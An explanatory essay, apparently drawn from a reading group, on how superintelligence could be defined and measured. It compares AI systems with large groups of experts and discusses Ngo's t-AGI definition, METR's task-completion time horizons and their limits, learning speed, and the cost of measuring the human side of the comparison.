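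The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a date, the standard would rise with every new AI system that experts could use. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, using what Bostrom calls their indirect reach. Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not do this in ten years with 2010 technology. The field of AI had the same ten years and did not produce a superintelligence by 2020, which gives this judgment some support.

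They considered an alternative definition that needs no date, under which a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They set this "human obsolescence" definition aside for two reasons. It could be much harder to meet, because people might keep improving a very capable system's results for a long time. It also suggests that people would no longer matter, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

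A fixed date creates another difficulty, because a machine built in 2030 could draw on everything published after 2010. If mathematicians settled a question in 2015, the machine could repeat the published proof, while the experts would have to find it themselves. Testers could avoid this by using only problems that are still unsolved.

Easy tasks are a problem too. If thirty thousand experts had ten years to translate one page, no machine could noticeably improve on their translation. For such tasks, the only sensible rule is to accept an equally good result in less time. Some other tasks, such as a five-year drug trial, can't be finished in the machine's one year, however fast it is. The word "virtually" allows such exceptions, but how many is unclear.

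### 300,000 person-years

If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts do 300,000 person-years of work in ten years. A machine that is ten times faster has one year to match them, so a single mind that thought like one expert would have to run 300,000 times faster than a person. If the experts worked 2,000 hours a year and the machine ran day and night, about 68,000 times faster would be enough. By the first calculation, Bostrom's emulation at 10,000 times human speed would need 30 years, and one at a million times would need less than four months.

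Many copies could share the work instead.

| Copies | Speed of each | Person-years supplied in one year | Longest chain of thought, in human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 times human | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 times | 300,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 10 times | 300,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | human speed | 300,000 | 1 |

The third row is the human group running ten times faster. If its members were as varied and well organised as the experts, it would produce the same results in a tenth of the time, and a somewhat larger or faster team would produce better ones. The threshold therefore doesn't require any single mind to be better than a human expert's. Genewein and colleagues accept this, and find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence.

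### Why equal effort can give unequal results

The last column of the table shows one reason. Suppose a problem needs five years of consecutive thought because each idea depends on the one before. The human experts can solve it within their ten years, but the 300,000 copies at human speed cannot solve it in one year, even though they supply just as many person-years. Only faster thinking can shorten the sequence, however many workers there are.

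Groups also have to communicate. Among 30,000 people there are about 450 million possible pairs, so most members never speak to each other and information passes through layers of managers. A single mind has none of these problems. Genewein and colleagues expect communication to hinder AI collectives less than human ones, because AIs can exchange information much faster. The head of a company staffed by AIs could talk to every employee, in a fairly literal sense.

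However, a group benefits from variety. Suppose each of 30,000 experts has one chance in 10,000 of thinking of the crucial idea. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 30,000 copies of one AI model all think alike, they all have the idea or all miss it, so the chance is still one in 10,000. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies with different instructions can gain the benefits of a varied group. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another, but only if it could abandon its own habits of thought.

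Even a well-organised, varied group might get less from each extra member. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, that planet would have 700,000 of them living at once. A participant in the reading group objected that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By his own unpublished count, the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 while the number of scientists rose by about as much, which implies that total output stayed about the same.

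He blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a tiny share of what other scientists write. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments needed little more than a flake of graphene and a few wires, but some years later a publishable result required several perfectly clean layers stacked in exact positions. The graphene example fits this explanation better than poor organisation, because the experiments became harder within a single small field. If the explanation holds generally, a machine would face the same increase in difficulty, and ten times the person-years would produce much less than ten times the discoveries.

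### Experts with a fixed amount of time

A simpler comparison varies only how much time people get. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. He chose experts because most people have never tried most specialised tasks, so beating them at programming or chess would show little.

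| Time for the experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | negotiating a business deal, developing an app |
| 1 month | founding a start-up, writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | almost everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require anyone to understand the whole. A reader objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes longer than a year and can't be divided that way. This is a good objection because a system that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new profession would still need people whenever a new kind of work appeared.

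For superhuman systems, Ngo adds the size of the group. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. By superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which beats all of humanity working together for a year. Humanity has about 27,000 times as many person-years in one year as 30,000 experts have in ten, but only a tenth as much time for consecutive thought. Neither standard is clearly harder to meet, because the larger group would be better at trying many ideas at once and the smaller one at a problem that takes five years of consecutive thought.

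Ngo confirmed in the comments that his definition compares what an AI system can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a fixed time. A machine that took a century to outdo what humanity does in a year would therefore qualify, though the threshold in *From AGI to ASI* would exclude it. Ngo's definition also sets no limit on computing power. He didn't expect the lack of either limit to matter much, because a system that can do a task at all can usually do it with a negligible share of the world's computers.

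How long a task takes a person can also be unclear. Another reader pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in a second, because he has spent decades thinking about it. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to test an AI system on the exact questions an expert has been studying, and that doing the research itself counts as a long task. Testers therefore have to decide how much the people may know before the timed task begins.

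### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies a similar idea to real tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers estimate this horizon.

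The researchers first pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and find the length at which that chance falls to 50%.

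In a simple version of such a curve, the odds of success are h / t, where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, which is an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. On a 16-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the machine takes. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, though their speed depends on the company that runs the model and the software around it. Moving a model to slower computers would not change its horizon. Adding more work of the same kind also does not make a task longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. A typical long task, by METR's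 measure, is fixing a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, although METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI notes. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, including the longest, the results don't show where its success rate would fall to 50%. The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

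METR extended its tests in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

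At METR's earlier rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, in less than three and a half years. That is a 1,250-fold increase, or about 10.3 doublings. A system with that horizon would complete only half of the tasks that take one person ten years, whereas the DeepMind threshold requires it to beat tens of thousands of people reliably. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues more generally that a 50% success rate reveals little about reliability.

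The projection also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

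Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that they were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, the tests may overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in those companies' own research, where the work is messier. Witkin criticises METR's sample of people in *Against the METR graph* as small and unrepresentative, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the original tasks involved dealing with other agents. That omission matters because coordination is a large part of the work of a group of 30,000 experts.

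### Speed of learning

A time horizon measures what a model can already do, whereas *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues for measuring how quickly it can learn. Yann LeCun and his three co-authors define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They argue that no list of skills can be complete, but testers can always set a new task and time how long the system takes to master it. Measuring learning speed would also address the objection to Ngo about learning a profession.

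The paper does not expect one system to be best at everything. It argues that because energy and computing power are limited, a system that has to do both protein folding and laundry folding will do worse at each than a specialist. A machine could therefore qualify as superintelligent by learning whichever task it was given, without having mastered the others.

Whether a system learns faster than experts depends on how testers measure speed. In 2017 the program AlphaZero taught itself chess and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. No person has learned chess so quickly. But it played many millions of games in that time, while someone who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000. Measured by the number of games, AlphaZero learned far more slowly than a grandmaster. Time is the natural measure for a system that can practise inside a computer,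 but the number of examples matters more in surgery or diplomacy, where nobody can practise on millions of patients or treaties.

### The missing human side

The main objection to comparing machines with large groups of experts is that nobody can have the experts do the work. At $150 an hour, 300,000 person-years of expert work would cost about $90 billion for a single task, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The experts would need ten years to finish, and the machine would be long out of date by then. The organisers also could not find tens of thousands of experts who had learned nothing since 2010.

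Testers could extrapolate from smaller comparisons, such as with one person working for a day, ten people for a week and a hundred for a month. The largest of these is only about eight person-years, so they would have to extrapolate by a factor of more than 30,000. The result would also depend on how much each extra person adds, which varies between tasks and which the reading group could not agree on.

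Another approach is to compare AI systems with work that people have already done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR concluded from interviews and an AI model's estimates that each one-percent gain had taken about 16 hours of human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

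This method requires no new human group, but the contest involved far less work than the 30,000 experts could do. If each one-percent gain took 16 hours, the whole 33-fold improvement took about 5,600 hours, or less than three person-years, which is about one hundred-thousandth of the time the experts would have.

Larger records of human effort exist for problems that whole fields have failed to solve. If tens of thousands of researchers had spent decades looking for a cure for a disease and a machine found one within a year, nobody would need to repeat the human work for comparison. But the machine would have had the field's published results to build on. To separate its contribution from theirs, testers would have to estimate how close the researchers already were to a cure, which the researchers themselves might not know.
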